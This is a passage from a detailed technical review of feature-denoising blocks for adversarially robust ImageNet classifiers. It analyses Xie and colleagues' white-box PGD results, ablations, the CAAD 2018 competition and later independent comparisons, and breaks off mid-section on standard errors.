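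At res2, the Gaussian filter needs about 3.8 billion multiplications per image to compute and apply the pair weights, compared with about 0.22 billion for an ordinary residual block at that stage. Adversarial training repeats this computation at every PGD step. The pair weights alone take up 39 megabytes per image at standard precision, or about 1.3 gigabytes for the 32 images that each GPU processed at once.

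The dot-product form has a shortcut. Put the N position vectors into the rows of a matrix X. The filter then computes (X Xᵀ) X / N, a product of three matrices, as *Compact Generalized Non-local Network* (2018) describes. X Xᵀ is the large table of pair weights, but the result is the same if the other multiplication comes first:

(X Xᵀ) X / N = X (Xᵀ X) / N

At res2, computing XᵀX first gives a 256×256 matrix instead of the larger position-by-position matrix XXᵀ, which cuts the number of multiplications from 5.0 billion to 0.41 billion. The released code computes XᵀX first at res2 and res3, and XXᵀ first at res4 and res5, where there are more channels than positions. This reordering doesn't work with softmax, which changes each entry of the position-by-position matrix before the second multiplication.

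The reordered formula also shows more clearly that the dot-product filter multiplies the vector at every position by the same matrix, Xᵀ X / N, which records how strongly the channels are active, separately and together, across the map. In the worked example, the matrix has the rows (3, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25), so it amplifies the first channel more than the second. The filter boosts patterns of activity that are common or strong in the image, relative to the rest. This works well against a stray value at one position, but it would work less well against false activity spread across the whole map, as appears in Xie and colleagues' pictures of attacked images.

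The position of the last block limits what some filters can do. After res5, the network averages each channel over all 49 positions and passes the averages to the final classification layer. A 3×3 mean filter just before this averaging changes little except the weight of the map's edges, so the fourth block of the mean-filter version is close to a null block. A non-local filter has more effect here because it gives some positions more influence than others on the final average.

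Xie and colleagues also built a larger version of ResNet-152 with a Gaussian block after each of its 50 residual blocks. To make training feasible, they followed Wang and colleagues in shrinking the map of x_j with 2×2 max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each square of four. The map of x_i stays at full size, so the number of pairs falls to a quarter, about 2.5 million at res2. Max pooling is a slightly odd choice for a denoising filter because it tends to keep the strong isolated values that the filter is supposed to suppress.

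The 50 convolutions add about 53 million weights, and half-width embeddings would add as many again, making the network nearly three times its original size. Any advantage over a plain ResNet-152 could therefore come partly from size, and Xie and colleagues reported no null version with 50 blocks. The network that won the 2018 competition also has a denoising block after every residual block, but its released code uses the dot-product form without embeddings or subsampling.

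### Gradients through the filter

A white-box attacker can compute gradients through every part of a denoising block. In the weighted filters, a small change to x_j alters y_i through the value that enters the average and through the weight it receives, and both effects are differentiable. The mean filter has constant weights, so only the first effect applies. In the median filter, the gradient passes only through the middle value and the other eight get none, but PGD can still use this gradient. Max pooling passes gradients in a similar way.

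Many defenses that filter pixels lack this property. Quantization, for example, rounds each pixel to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to follow. Image quilting rebuilds a picture from stored patches and causes the same problem because it switches abruptly between them.

Pixel filters that block gradients offer little protection against a determined attacker. Athalye and colleagues got around them by running the real filter forward and substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, often one that treats the filter's output as equal to its input. Not all pixel filters block gradients. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues, for example, is a neural network, so an attacker can differentiate through it.

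The denoising blocks are differentiable, so PGD can attack them directly, both in the white-box tests and during training. In the released code, the training attack runs through the whole network, including the blocks, with batch normalization in test-time mode. The adversarial images therefore change as the filters change.

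## What the blocks added in the original white-box tests

Xie and colleagues found that adding four denoising blocks to a ResNet-152 raised its robust accuracy by 3 to 4 points over the same network without them, with the same training and white-box attacks for both. The better-known gain of almost 28 points over adversarial logit pairing comes mostly from how they trained all of their networks.

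### The shared training recipe

For each mini-batch, PGD-30 altered every image by up to 16/255 with a step size of 1, pushing it toward a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack started from the clean image in 20% of the mini-batches and from a random point within the limit in the rest. The network then updated its weights once, using only the attacked images.

Each mini-batch held 4,096 images, 32 on each of 128 GPUs. Training lasted 110 epochs, or passes through the training set, for a total of about 34,000 weight updates and a million PGD steps. The learning rate, which scales each update, fell by a factor of 10 at epochs 35, 70 and 95. Label smoothing of 0.1 set the target probability for the correct class to about 0.9 instead of 1. The ResNet-152 without blocks took about 52 hours to train, or nearly 6,700 GPU-hours, and the ResNet-101 took 38 hours.

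The white-box tests used the same kind of attack, PGD, on the validation images, but with 10 to 2,000 steps. An image counted as correct only if the network still gave its true class, so an attack that missed its target but caused another mistake also succeeded. Xie and colleagues also tried a one-step attack, its iterative version, and a version with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. PGD was the strongest of the four.

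### The gain over the baseline

The denoising network in this table has four Gaussian non-local blocks, the best version they tested.

| Attack | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 with blocks | Gain from blocks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 49.7% | 52.5% | 55.7% | 3.2 |
| PGD-20 | 47.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 3.3 |
| PGD-50 | 40.8% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 4.1 |
| PGD-100 | 38.7% | 41.7% | 45.5% | 3.8 |
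| PGD-2000 | 35.8% | 39.2% | 42.6% | 3.4 |

The denoising blocks raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.1 points at every attack length. With 50,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points, so the choice of images can't explain the gain. The attack had also nearly stopped improving at the highest step counts, and the last increase in steps left the baseline's accuracy slightly higher, at 39.2% instead of 38.9%.

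In the abstract, Xie and colleagues compared their 55.7% with the 27.9% of Kannan and colleagues. Facebook AI's June 2019 blog post, *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness*, repeated this comparison without mentioning the baseline, a ResNet-152 without any blocks, which already scored 52.5%. The baseline accounts for 24.6 of the 27.8 points of improvement, or 88%, and the blocks account for the other 12%. Even the smaller ResNet-101 beat the earlier record by 21.8 points.

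Several differences could explain why the baseline was so much better. The 27.9% came from an Inception v3, a different network with a different implementation, and Xie and colleagues described this as a comparison of whole systems. Kannan and colleagues had also trained on a mix of clean and attacked images, which probably mattered a lot. Xie and Yuille later found that removing the clean images raised robustness by 18.3% in networks with batch normalization.

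A gain of 3 to 4 points is still useful on ImageNet and is roughly what 51 more layers provide. Going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 added 2.8 points under PGD-10 and 3.4 under PGD-2000. In slides for a talk on the work, Xie and colleagues described the blocks as nearly as powerful as about 500 additional layers. Their ResNet-638 without blocks scored 57.3% under PGD-10 and 46.1% under PGD-100, only 1.6 and 0.6 points more than the ResNet-152 with blocks. The comparison is correct but favors the blocks, because depth had diminishing returns by then. The 486 layers between ResNet-152 and ResNet-638 added less than five points.

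The gain also doesn't look like gradient masking. Increasing the attack from 10 to 2,000 PGD steps lowered accuracy by 13.1 points for the network with blocks and 13.3 for the baseline. If the filters only made the gradients harder to follow, the longer attack should have closed the gap between the two networks. This evidence is limited, however, because extra steps would not reveal masking that defeats PGD regardless of the number of steps.

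The only other network with denoising blocks that has white-box results is the competition winner, a ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block. ResNeXt is a relative of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups. The winner scored 56.0% under PGD-10 but 40.4% under PGD-100, and the second score is lower than the ResNet-152 without blocks achieved. Its training settings were slightly different, and Xie and colleagues reported no ResNeXt-101 without blocks, so it is unclear whether the blocks helped.

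### Extra weights or filtering

Four denoising blocks add weights and layers as well as filters, so Xie and colleagues trained two control networks to separate the effects. One had four null blocks, and the other had four more ordinary residual blocks, making it essentially a ResNet-164. They also trained six networks, each with a different filter: the mean, the median, and the dot-product and Gaussian forms of both the bilateral and non-local filters. They trained all of these networks adversarially and tested them against PGD attacks of up to 100 steps.

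All six networks with filters beat the baseline and both controls. The Gaussian non-local version did best, marginally ahead of the dot-product version. The control with extra residual blocks also improved on the baseline, so the best filter's advantage over simply making the network deeper is smaller than the 3.2 points in the table. Most of these results appeared only as curves, without printed values, so small differences between the filters are hard to judge.

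The number of weights does not explain the ranking. The null block did worse than the mean, median and dot-product blocks, which are the same size. The dot-product block did almost as well as the Gaussian block, which has twice as many weights. If the four residual blocks were also placed one per stage, they added about 5.9 million weights, close to the 5.6 million added by the null blocks.

The null block is also a weak control because it adds weights but very little new computation. Without a filter, the block computes x_i + BN(W x_i), which at test time is a linear mixing of the channels at each position, plus a constant. The non-local, bilateral and median filters are all nonlinear, so they might outperform the null block for reasons unrelated to noise. The extra residual blocks partly address this weakness, since they contain ReLUs and 3×3 convolutions.

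The mean block and the null block are both linear and have the same number of weights. They differ only in that the mean block first averages each 3×3 patch, and the network with mean blocks was more robust. Adding four ordinary residual blocks helped less, even though each contains a 3×3 convolution, which could learn to compute the same average. However, those blocks first reduce the channels to a quarter of their number, so they couldn't have smoothed every channel separately. These results are the best evidence in the original experiments that smoothing itself is useful. They also suggest that at least some of the gain doesn't depend on context from distant parts of the image, although the local filters had no convincing advantage over the null block under transfer attacks.

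The two controls could have finished last by chance, but this is not very likely. If all eight networks with added blocks were equally good, the controls would take the last two places about one time in 28.

### Removing the convolution or the skip connection

Xie and colleagues also tested the Gaussian non-local block without its 1×1 convolution, so that the filter's output was added directly to the block's input. Accuracy fell from 55.7% to 52.1% under PGD-10 and from 45.5% to 36.8% under PGD-100. This version was less accurate than the network with no blocks, by only 0.4 percentage points under PGD-10 but by 4.9 under PGD-100.

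Removing the skip connection was even worse, because training became unstable and the loss did not fall. That version therefore has no accuracy to report. Without the skip connection, everything the later layers receive has to pass through a filter four times.

"Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness" concludes that denoising alone is not sufficient and that the network has to learn how to combine the filtered and unfiltered features. This fits the results, but the scale of the features could also partly explain them. The paper doesn't specify whether the batch normalization layer was removed along with the convolution. If it was, the network lost its control over how much the filter contributes.

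### Accuracy on clean images

With ordinary training on clean images, the blocks barely changed accuracy. The plain ResNet-152 scored 78.91%, and two more training runs of the same network scored within 0.05 points of that. Among the networks with filters, the median version scored lowest, 0.12 points below the plain network, and the Gaussian non-local version scored highest, 0.17 points above it. Null blocks added 0.15 points and extra residual blocks added 0.13, so even the best filter was indistinguishable from a block with no filter.

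Adversarial training changed this, even though the test images were still clean.

| Training images | ResNet-152 | With Gaussian non-local blocks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.91% | 79.08% | 0.17 |
| Attacked | 62.32% | 65.30% | 2.98 |

Xie and colleagues proposed that the blocks reduce feature noise that appears only when the network classifies adversarial images, and they took the lack of a gain after ordinary training as support. The second row of the table, which covers images that were not attacked, fits this explanation less well. These images have no adversarial noise to remove, but the blocks improved accuracy on them nearly as much as under PGD-10.

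### A better fit to adversarial images

Another explanation is that the blocks help the network learn more from attacked images. These images are harder to classify than clean ones, and a network that learns more from them might do better on any test image, attacked or not. The filter would then not have to remove the attacker's change at test time. If removing that change were the main effect, the blocks should reduce the damage from an attack and leave clean accuracy about the same.

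The published accuracies allow a rough test of this. One measure of the attack's damage is the drop from clean accuracy in percentage points, and another is the share of clean accuracy that remains.

| Attack | Points lost without blocks | Points lost with blocks | Share kept without blocks | Share kept with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 9.8 | 9.6 | 84% | 85% |
| PGD-100 | 20.6 | 19.8 | 67% | 70% |
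| PGD-2000 | 23.1 | 22.7 | 63% | 65% |

The blocks hardly reduced the number of points lost to the attack. PGD-2000 lowered accuracy by 23.1 points without them and 22.7 with them, so 3.0 of the 3.4 points gained under attack were already present on clean images. The blocks look better when the loss is measured as a share of clean accuracy. If the network with blocks had kept 63% of its clean accuracy, as the baseline did, it would have scored 41.1% under PGD-2000. It scored 42.6%, so by this measure 1.9 points of the gain came with the higher clean accuracy and 1.5 from better resistance to the attack. Depending on the measure, between a little over half and almost all of the gain therefore goes along with a general improvement in classification.

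Xie and colleagues suggested something close to this in their conclusion, writing that such designs may be more appropriate for "modeling the underlying distribution of adversarial images". Xie's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Representation Learning and Beyond* (2020), lists adding denoising blocks alongside making networks wider or deeper as ways to enlarge a network's capacity.

Results at different depths suggest that a ResNet-152 has enough capacity for clean images but not for attacked ones, which could explain why extra capacity would help it only with adversarial training. With ordinary training, non-local blocks raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 by 0.7 points but that of a ResNet-152 hardly at all, presumably because the deeper network could already learn most of what the blocks offered. With adversarial training, however, a ResNet-152 was still clearly better than a ResNet-101,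 and a ResNet-638 was better again.

But added capacity can't be the whole explanation, since the null blocks and the extra residual blocks added a similar number of weights and did less well. Xie and colleagues' talk slides also include a ResNet-638 with denoising blocks, which scored 61.3% under PGD-10 and 49.9% under PGD-100. It beat the plain ResNet-638 by 4.0 and 3.8 points, gains at least as large as those in the ResNet-152. If the blocks merely substituted for depth, they should have helped less in a network with four times as many layers. However, the slides mark the ResNet-638 with denoising blocks with an unexplained asterisk, so it may have differed from the plain one in some other way.

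Higher clean accuracy is also consistent with filtering. If the filters suppress part of the attack, the other layers might keep using more of the non-robust features that adversarial training discourages, and the network would then classify clean images better. Xie and colleagues did not report accuracy on attacked training images, which would help settle the matter by showing whether the blocks improve the fit to the training data. They also did not compare networks of equal clean accuracy with and without the blocks, which would be another useful test.

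For now, a better fit seems the simpler explanation for most of the gain, because it accounts for both the clean and the attacked results. It is consistent with the mean filter's success if smoothing is simply useful in a network that has to learn from attacked images. The figures give much less support to the stronger idea that the blocks remove the attacker's noise, since the attacks remained almost as damaging as before.

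### Single runs and a single type of attack

Xie and colleagues trained the baseline three times on clean images but reported no repeated runs of adversarial training, which is understandable given that each network takes thousands of GPU-hours. Xie's thesis, almost two years later, reports the same results without further runs. The three clean runs differed by only 0.09 points, but adversarial training could easily vary more. A gain of over 3 points would probably remain even if adversarial runs varied several times as much as the clean ones, but the order of the six filters might change, and the margin between the weakest filter and the extra residual blocks might disappear.

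The Gaussian non-local version was the best of six compared on the same validation images that supplied the final scores. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate that version's performance, but probably not by much here, since the dot-product version scored nearly as high.

The narrow range of attacks is a more serious limitation. Every white-box test used random targets and a perturbation limit of 16/255, as in training, and differed from the training attack mainly in the number of iterations. The gain may therefore not carry over to untargeted attacks, which other researchers later used to retest the network. The original tests also do not cover smaller limits such as 4/255, where the changes are much harder to see and the benefit of the blocks might be larger or smaller.

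## The 2018 competition and other transfer attacks

Xie and colleagues chose the white-box attacks on their networks, but rival teams supplied the attacks in the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). A network with denoising blocks won the defense track by almost ten points. Xie and colleagues reported no result for the same network without blocks, so the win alone doesn't show how much the blocks contributed. In their closest controlled test, which used a ResNet-152 and five older attacks, four blocks added 3.3 points and fifty blocks added 6.4.

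### From the 2017 contest to CAAD

CAAD took its format from a contest that Google Brain organized for the 2017 NIPS conference on machine learning. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest. Teams submitted attack programs, which altered photographs, and defense programs, which labeled the altered photographs. The organizers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, clipped any change that exceeded the limit, and ran every defense on the results. Attackers could not query the defenses, so all the attacks were transfer attacks. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

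The organizers held a contest because researchers who test their own defense may miss the one attack that breaks it, while independent attackers have an incentive to find it. They considered a contest weaker than a mathematical proof of robustness but much closer to a real attack than a test by the defense's inventors.

GeekPwn, a hacking contest in Shanghai, hosted the 2018 competition. According to GeekPwn (2018), nearly a hundred teams took part over several months. Sharma, Le and Alzantot's team won both attack tracks and came third in defense. Their paper, *CAAD 2018: Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2018), lists the rule changes. The new scoring rule comes from Xie and colleagues.

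| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation limit | 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 or 16/255, chosen at random | 32/255, known in advance |
| Time allowed | 100 images in 500 seconds | 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds, on a faster GPU |
| Defense score | Average over all attacks | All-or-nothing |

The new limit was twice the one that Xie and colleagues used in training, and changes of that size are often easy to see.

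The contest images were also easier than ImageNet's. In 2017 the organizers collected new photographs, labeled them with an existing classifier and checked the labels by hand, which favors images that classifiers label correctly. Sharma and colleagues found that an Inception v3 model misclassified only 3.1% of the 1,000 development images, compared with about 22% of ImageNet's validation images. The 2018 test set was secret and "ImageNet-like". If the organizers built it the same way, a network would score higher on it than on ImageNet under the same attacks.

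### All-or-nothing scoring

For a defense d, a set A of attacks and N images x_k with labels y_k, the 2017 score was the average

(1 / (|A| · N)) Σ_a Σ_k [d(a(x_k)) = y_k]

where the square brackets equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The 2018 rule multiplies over the attacks instead of averaging:

(1 / N) Σ_k Π_a [d(a(x_k)) = y_k]

A single misclassification makes the product for that image zero, so the classifier in effect faces one attacker who tries every attack on each image and keeps whichever works.

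Suppose three defenses each face five attackers on ten images.

| Defense | Average | Against its worst attacker | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right on every image from four attackers, wrong on every image from the fifth | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| B: each attacker fools it on two images, never the same two | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| C: right on the same five images whoever attacks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

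Under the 2017 rule, A and B would tie for first place. Under the 2018 rule, C wins and the other two score nothing. Defense A has a single weak spot, and one attacker who finds it cancels out its success against the other four. No attacker is especially effective against Defense B, but its mistakes fall on different images each time. This second problem becomes severe with 48 attackers. A defense that classified 90% of images correctly against each attacker, with independent errors, would be right on all 48 versions of an image only 0.6% of the time. In practice the errors overlap, because some images are easier to attack than others.

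The winner of the 2017 contest, the denoiser of Liao and colleagues, is a real example of defense A. It averaged 95.3% over all attacks but scored 11.8% against the most damaging one, so its all-or-nothing score could not have exceeded 11.8%. The 24th-place entry averaged 87.2% but scored 53.6% against its most damaging attack, the highest worst-case score in the contest.

Xie and colleagues retested the 2017 winner on ImageNet's validation images, using the five best 2017 attacks, a limit of 32/255 and all-or-nothing scoring. It scored 0.04%, or about 20 images out of 50,000. Without the two most damaging attacks, it scored 13.4%.

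### The attacks and the rival defenses

Many of the 2018 attacks were improved versions of 2017 ones, because the earlier contest required participants to release their code. An iterative gradient attack with momentum won both attack tracks in 2017. The untargeted version attacked eight networks at once by averaging their logits, since an image that fools eight networks is more likely to fool another. The 2018 time limit was tighter, so Sharma and colleagues could run only seven steps of it instead of ten. It came seventh when they submitted it to a development round with the larger perturbation limit.

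Sharma and colleagues switched to an adversarial transformation network, a neural network trained to turn a clean photograph into an adversarial one in a single pass. All the slow optimization happens before the contest, so the time limit hardly matters. They used a network trained for changes of up to 16/255 and doubled the changes it produced. *CAAD 2018: Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network* (2018) reports second and third place in the untargeted track with the same kind of attack.

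On the 1,000 development images, this attack fooled Liao and colleagues' denoiser from the 2017 competition every time. It fooled that year's runner-up, a defense based on random resizing and padding that Xie had helped to design, 99.9% of the time. The momentum attack fooled the two defenses on 70% and 72% of images, respectively. The transformation network erased fine textures and added patterns like interlocking pieces, which led most classifiers to label the image "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the photograph showed.

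Targeted attacks had barely transferred in 2017. Against the denoiser, the winning momentum attack reached its target class on none of the development images. Sharma and colleagues blurred the gradient with a Gaussian filter before each step and randomly resized the image during the attack. With these changes, ten steps reached the target on 62.0% of images. The team couldn't fully explain why blurring helped so much. *CAAD 2018: Iterative Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Zhang and Yu, 2018) describes the attack that came fifth in the targeted track, a more conventional iterative attack on several classifiers.

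Sharma and colleagues' own defense kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, which leaves four levels: 0–63, 64–127, 128–191 and 192–255. This removes small changes to most pixels. They argued that it would also remove a perturbation of 32, but a change that large can push any pixel with a value from 32 to 223 into a neighboring level. The defense then passed the coarse image to five publicly released networks that other researchers had trained on attacked images. This version classified 39.6% of development images correctly under the momentum attack but only 2.0% under the transformation network.

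To fix this, Sharma and colleagues added random noise to the input and a rule specific to their own attack, which gave the second answer whenever the top answer was "jigsaw puzzle". Accuracy rose to 42.0% against the transformation network and was 44.2% under the momentum attack. They acknowledged that the rule worked only because they knew exactly which attack they were defending against. The defense came third, but its all-or-nothing score was below 10%.

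### The winning entry

The network of Xie and colleagues scored 50.6% against 48 attackers, the highest of more than 20 defense entries. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry scored less than 10%, many of them less than 1%. *CAAD 2018: Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network* reports that there were 1,000 evaluation images, which would give each of the top two scores a standard error of about 1.6 points. The lead is therefore too large to be explained by the organizers' choice of images.

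The winner was a single ResNeXt-101 with a non-local denoising block after every residual block. It classified one crop of each image without averaging several networks, whereas Liao and colleagues had averaged four in 2017. The runner-up was TSAIL, the Tsinghua University team behind that 2017 entry. Neither GeekPwn nor Xie and colleagues described TSAIL's 2018 defense, so it is impossible to say whether that defense also used large-scale adversarial training or what the winner did better.

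Adversarial training probably explains most of the gap between the winner and the entries below 10%. In the five-attacker test, a ResNet-152 with plain adversarial training and no filter scored 43.1%, compared with 0.04% for the 2017 winner. In the 2019 blog post, Xie and colleagues also called their large-scale training system "important to the success".

The winning defense may also have benefited from how the attackers prepared. They chose source networks partly by guessing what defenders would use, and the published lists contain only normally trained networks and a few trained against one-step attacks. Sharma and colleagues considered adversarial training on ImageNet computationally impractical. The winning entry, trained against PGD-30 on 128 GPUs, was therefore unlike any of these source networks, and transfer attacks tend to work less well on networks that differ in kind from their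 sources. Any network trained this way would have the same advantage, with or without denoising blocks.

### How much the blocks contributed

The five-attacker test is the closest thing to a matched comparison for the competition. The networks below are all adversarially trained ResNet-152s, and the scores are all-or-nothing on ImageNet's validation images, with perturbations of up to 32/255.

| Network | Accuracy | Gain over baseline (points) |
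|---|---|---|
| No added blocks | 43.1% | |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% | 1.0 |
| Four blocks with local filters (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6–44.4% | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% | 3.1 |
| Four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% | 3.3 |
| Gaussian non-local blocks after all 50 residual blocks | 49.5% | 6.4 |

Dot-product blocks score 2.1 points higher than null blocks. This difference is the fairest estimate of what the filter itself adds, because the two kinds of block have the same number of weights. Null blocks, which have no filter, still provide about a third of the improvement that dot-product blocks do. Each score comes from a single training run, as in the white-box tests, but 2.1 points on 50,000 images is about ten times the standard error of one score.

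The local filters did no better than the null blocks, with results within a fraction of a point. This is a problem for the idea that the blocks protect the network by smoothing out noise, since a 3×3 mean is the simplest smoothing filter. Under white-box attacks, every local filter had beaten the null block. Xie and colleagues concluded that non-local filtering matters more than local filtering against these transfer attacks. A non-local block also supplies context from distant parts of the image, which a 3×3 filter does not, and this could explain the pattern without any denoising.

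Another interpretation is more favorable to denoising. One of the two attacks that were most effective against the 2017 winner was a transformation network like the one that covers photographs with jigsaw patterns. Averaging over a small patch would not remove patterns that large, whereas a non-local filter could compare them with the rest of the image. Separate scores for each attack would help test this, but Xie and colleagues published only combined scores.

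As in the white-box tests, the network with Gaussian blocks was also more accurate on unattacked images. The blocks had raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points, and most of the 3.3-point gain against the five attackers accompanies this improvement. The attackers lowered the baseline's accuracy by 19.2 points and that of the network with blocks by 18.9, leaving them with 69% and 71% of their clean accuracy, respectively.

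Adding denoising blocks throughout the network nearly doubled the gain, to 6.4 points. This design is the closest to the winning entry and also the hardest to interpret, because there is no control network of the same size. If the null block's share of the gain stayed at about a third, filtering would account for roughly four points, but there is no particular reason to expect the share to stay the same.

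If the denoising blocks added 6.4 points in the competition, as they did in the ResNet-152, the same ResNeXt-101 without them would have scored about 44%, still ahead of the runner-up's 40.8%. This is a rough guess, because the competition used a different network, different images and almost ten times as many attackers, any of which could have increased or reduced the blocks' effect. But the win would have depended on the blocks only if they added nearly ten points, about 1.5 times their gain in the ResNet-152.

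Xie and colleagues' winning network scored 40.4% under white-box PGD-100, lower than their ResNet-152 with only four denoising blocks, so the score in this transfer competition is not a reliable measure of white-box robustness.

### A later transfer attack

Transfer attacks have improved a great deal since 2018. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) presents one of the stronger ones. An ordinary attack often produces an image that only narrowly fools the source network, so a small change to the image, or a slightly different network, undoes the attack. At each step, this method first finds the small extra change that would most weaken the attack, then updates the image so that the attack works even with that change added. As a result, images close to the final one also fool the source network.

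The test used the released ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks, untargeted attacks at 16/255, and 1,000 images from the 2017 contest. The attacks were generated on four source networks together. The table shows how often three existing attacks succeeded with and without the new method.

| Target network | Existing attacks | With the new method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks, trained at 16/255 | 44.1–45.0% | 44.4–45.7% |
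| ResNet-50 without blocks, trained at 4/255 | 32.4–35.8% | 34.4–37.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* | 50.9–82.7% | 72.3–91.6% |

The method hardly helped against the denoising network. Qin, Fan and colleagues gave two possible reasons. The non-local blocks may smooth the network's decision boundary, and the network had trained on perturbations as large as those in the test. They checked the second by raising the attack limit to 20/255. At that limit, the method raised the success rate of one of the three existing attacks from 48.3% to 50.7%, a gain of 2.4 points compared with 0.3 at the original limit. This supports the second explanation. They didn't test the first, which would have needed a network trained at 16/255 without the blocks.

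The second row of the table also gives a reason to doubt that the blocks are responsible. The new method added only 0.8 to 2.1 points against the ResNet-50, which had plain adversarial training and no blocks. Resistance to this method therefore seems to come with multi-step adversarial training against per-pixel changes, whether or not the network has denoising blocks.

The existing attacks succeeded less often against the ResNet-50 than against the denoising network. This isn't good evidence that the blocks do harm, because the two networks also differ in depth and in the perturbation limit used in training. The success rates also count every misclassified image, including those that a network would get wrong without an attack. Training at 16/255 usually lowers clean accuracy more than training at 4/255, which could account for some of the difference in success rates.

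Other papers on transfer attacks report results for a defense labeled "FD", but the abbreviation can stand for feature distillation, which compresses the input image with a modified form of JPEG before an ordinary network classifies it. Results for feature distillation don't apply to denoising blocks.

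## Independent comparisons with plain adversarial training

No independent test on ImageNet has found a clear advantage for denoising blocks over plain adversarial training when the attacker may aim for any wrong class. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with the blocks and one without, both against perturbations of up to 4/255. Under an untargeted attack, the network with blocks had an accuracy of 38.9% and the plain one 39.7%. At 16/255, on networks that Xie and colleagues had released, the one with blocks did better, at 7.5% against 6.3%. Each test used only 1,000 images, too few to tell which network was better. The blocks do seem to help against random-targeted attacks, which aim for a randomly chosen wrong class.

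### What a fair comparison requires

The network with denoising blocks should be built on the same standard network, or backbone, that it is compared with, because extra depth alone can raise accuracy as much as the blocks do. The two networks should also share a training recipe. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) tested two plain ResNet-152 networks under a PGD-1000 attack. The one trained against PGD-10 scored 29.5% and the one trained against PGD-30 scored 36.2%, a difference about twice the original gain from the blocks.

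A comparison should test both networks with the same attack at the same perturbation limit, preferably at several limits, because the ranking can change with the limit. On CIFAR-10, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* that a training method called TRADES was more robust than plain adversarial training at a limit of about 13/255 but less robust at about 38/255.

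Because the blocks add weights, the comparison should include a third network with null blocks or extra ordinary layers, to measure how much added capacity achieves without a filter. Each network should be trained several times, since two runs of the same recipe can produce different scores.

Two more groups have published comparisons. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues attacked the two released ResNet-152s (*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, 2019). Guo, Yang and colleagues added the blocks to two smaller networks on CIFAR-10 (*When NAS Meets Robustness*, 2019).

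| Study | Networks | Same training? | Attack | Capacity control? | Repeated runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152, ImageNet, 16/255 | Yes | Random-targeted | Yes | No |
| Qin and colleagues | ResNet-152, ImageNet, 4/255 | Apparently | Mainly untargeted | No | No |
| Qin and colleagues; Gowal and colleagues | Released ResNet-152s, ImageNet, 16/255 | Yes | Mainly untargeted | No | No |
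| Zoran and colleagues | ResNet-152, ImageNet, 16/255 | Unclear | Random-targeted | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-18 and RobNet, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Yes | PGD-100 | No | No |

None of the later studies included a capacity control, so they cannot separate the effect of the filter from that of the extra weights. The three ImageNet studies are also not independent of one another, since all three come from DeepMind and have Sven Gowal and Pushmeet Kohli among their authors.

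### Two tests by Qin and colleagues

Qin and colleagues used the plain and denoising networks as baselines for their own training method, local linearity regularization. For perturbations of up to 4/255, they trained both networks themselves against PGD-30. The plain one took 36 hours to train on 128 Google TPU cores. For perturbations of up to 16/255, they attacked the networks that Xie and colleagues had published.

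The untargeted attack was stronger than the 2018 PGD attack in several ways. It directly raised the logit of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to the correct class. It replaced signed-gradient steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step for each pixel, and reduced the step size twice during the run. It also ran 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points and counted as successful if any of the 20 runs fooled the network.

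| | Plain, 4/255 | With blocks, 4/255 | Plain, 16/255 | With blocks, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 69.2% | 69.7% | 64.1% | 66.8% |
| Accuracy under the untargeted attack | 39.7% | 38.9% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Success rate of the random-targeted attack | 0.5% | 0.4% | 40.0% | 38.0% |

In the last row, a lower number is better for the defender. At 4/255, the two success rates correspond to five images and four, too few to judge the effect of the blocks.

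The 4/255 test differs from the original experiments in its activation function as well as its perturbation limit and attack. Qin and colleagues replaced the ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve of similar shape. On CIFAR-10, this change alone raised the accuracy of a network given plain adversarial training from 52.3% to 55.3% under the untargeted attack, so the plain ImageNet network may already have had an improvement that the 2018 baseline lacked. Softplus might also affect the filters. It returns 0.69 for an input of zero, so every channel is at least slightly active at every position, and positions with nothing in common look somewhat more alike.

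The paper's appendix gives the learning rate, batch size and schedule for its own method on ImageNet but not for the two baselines. It also doesn't specify which filter the blocks used or whether the training attacks were targeted. The two networks had the same number of PGD steps and presumably the same settings otherwise. But too much has changed since 2018 to attribute the missing gain at 4/255 to any one change.

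The clean accuracies fit the idea that the blocks mainly help a network learn from difficult training images. In the original results, the blocks raised clean accuracy by 0.17 points with ordinary training and by 3.0 points with training at 16/255. The gain at 4/255 was 0.5 points, so the gains grew as the training images became harder, although the 4/255 figure is very uncertain.

### How much 1,000 images can show

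If a network classifies a share p of n test images correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

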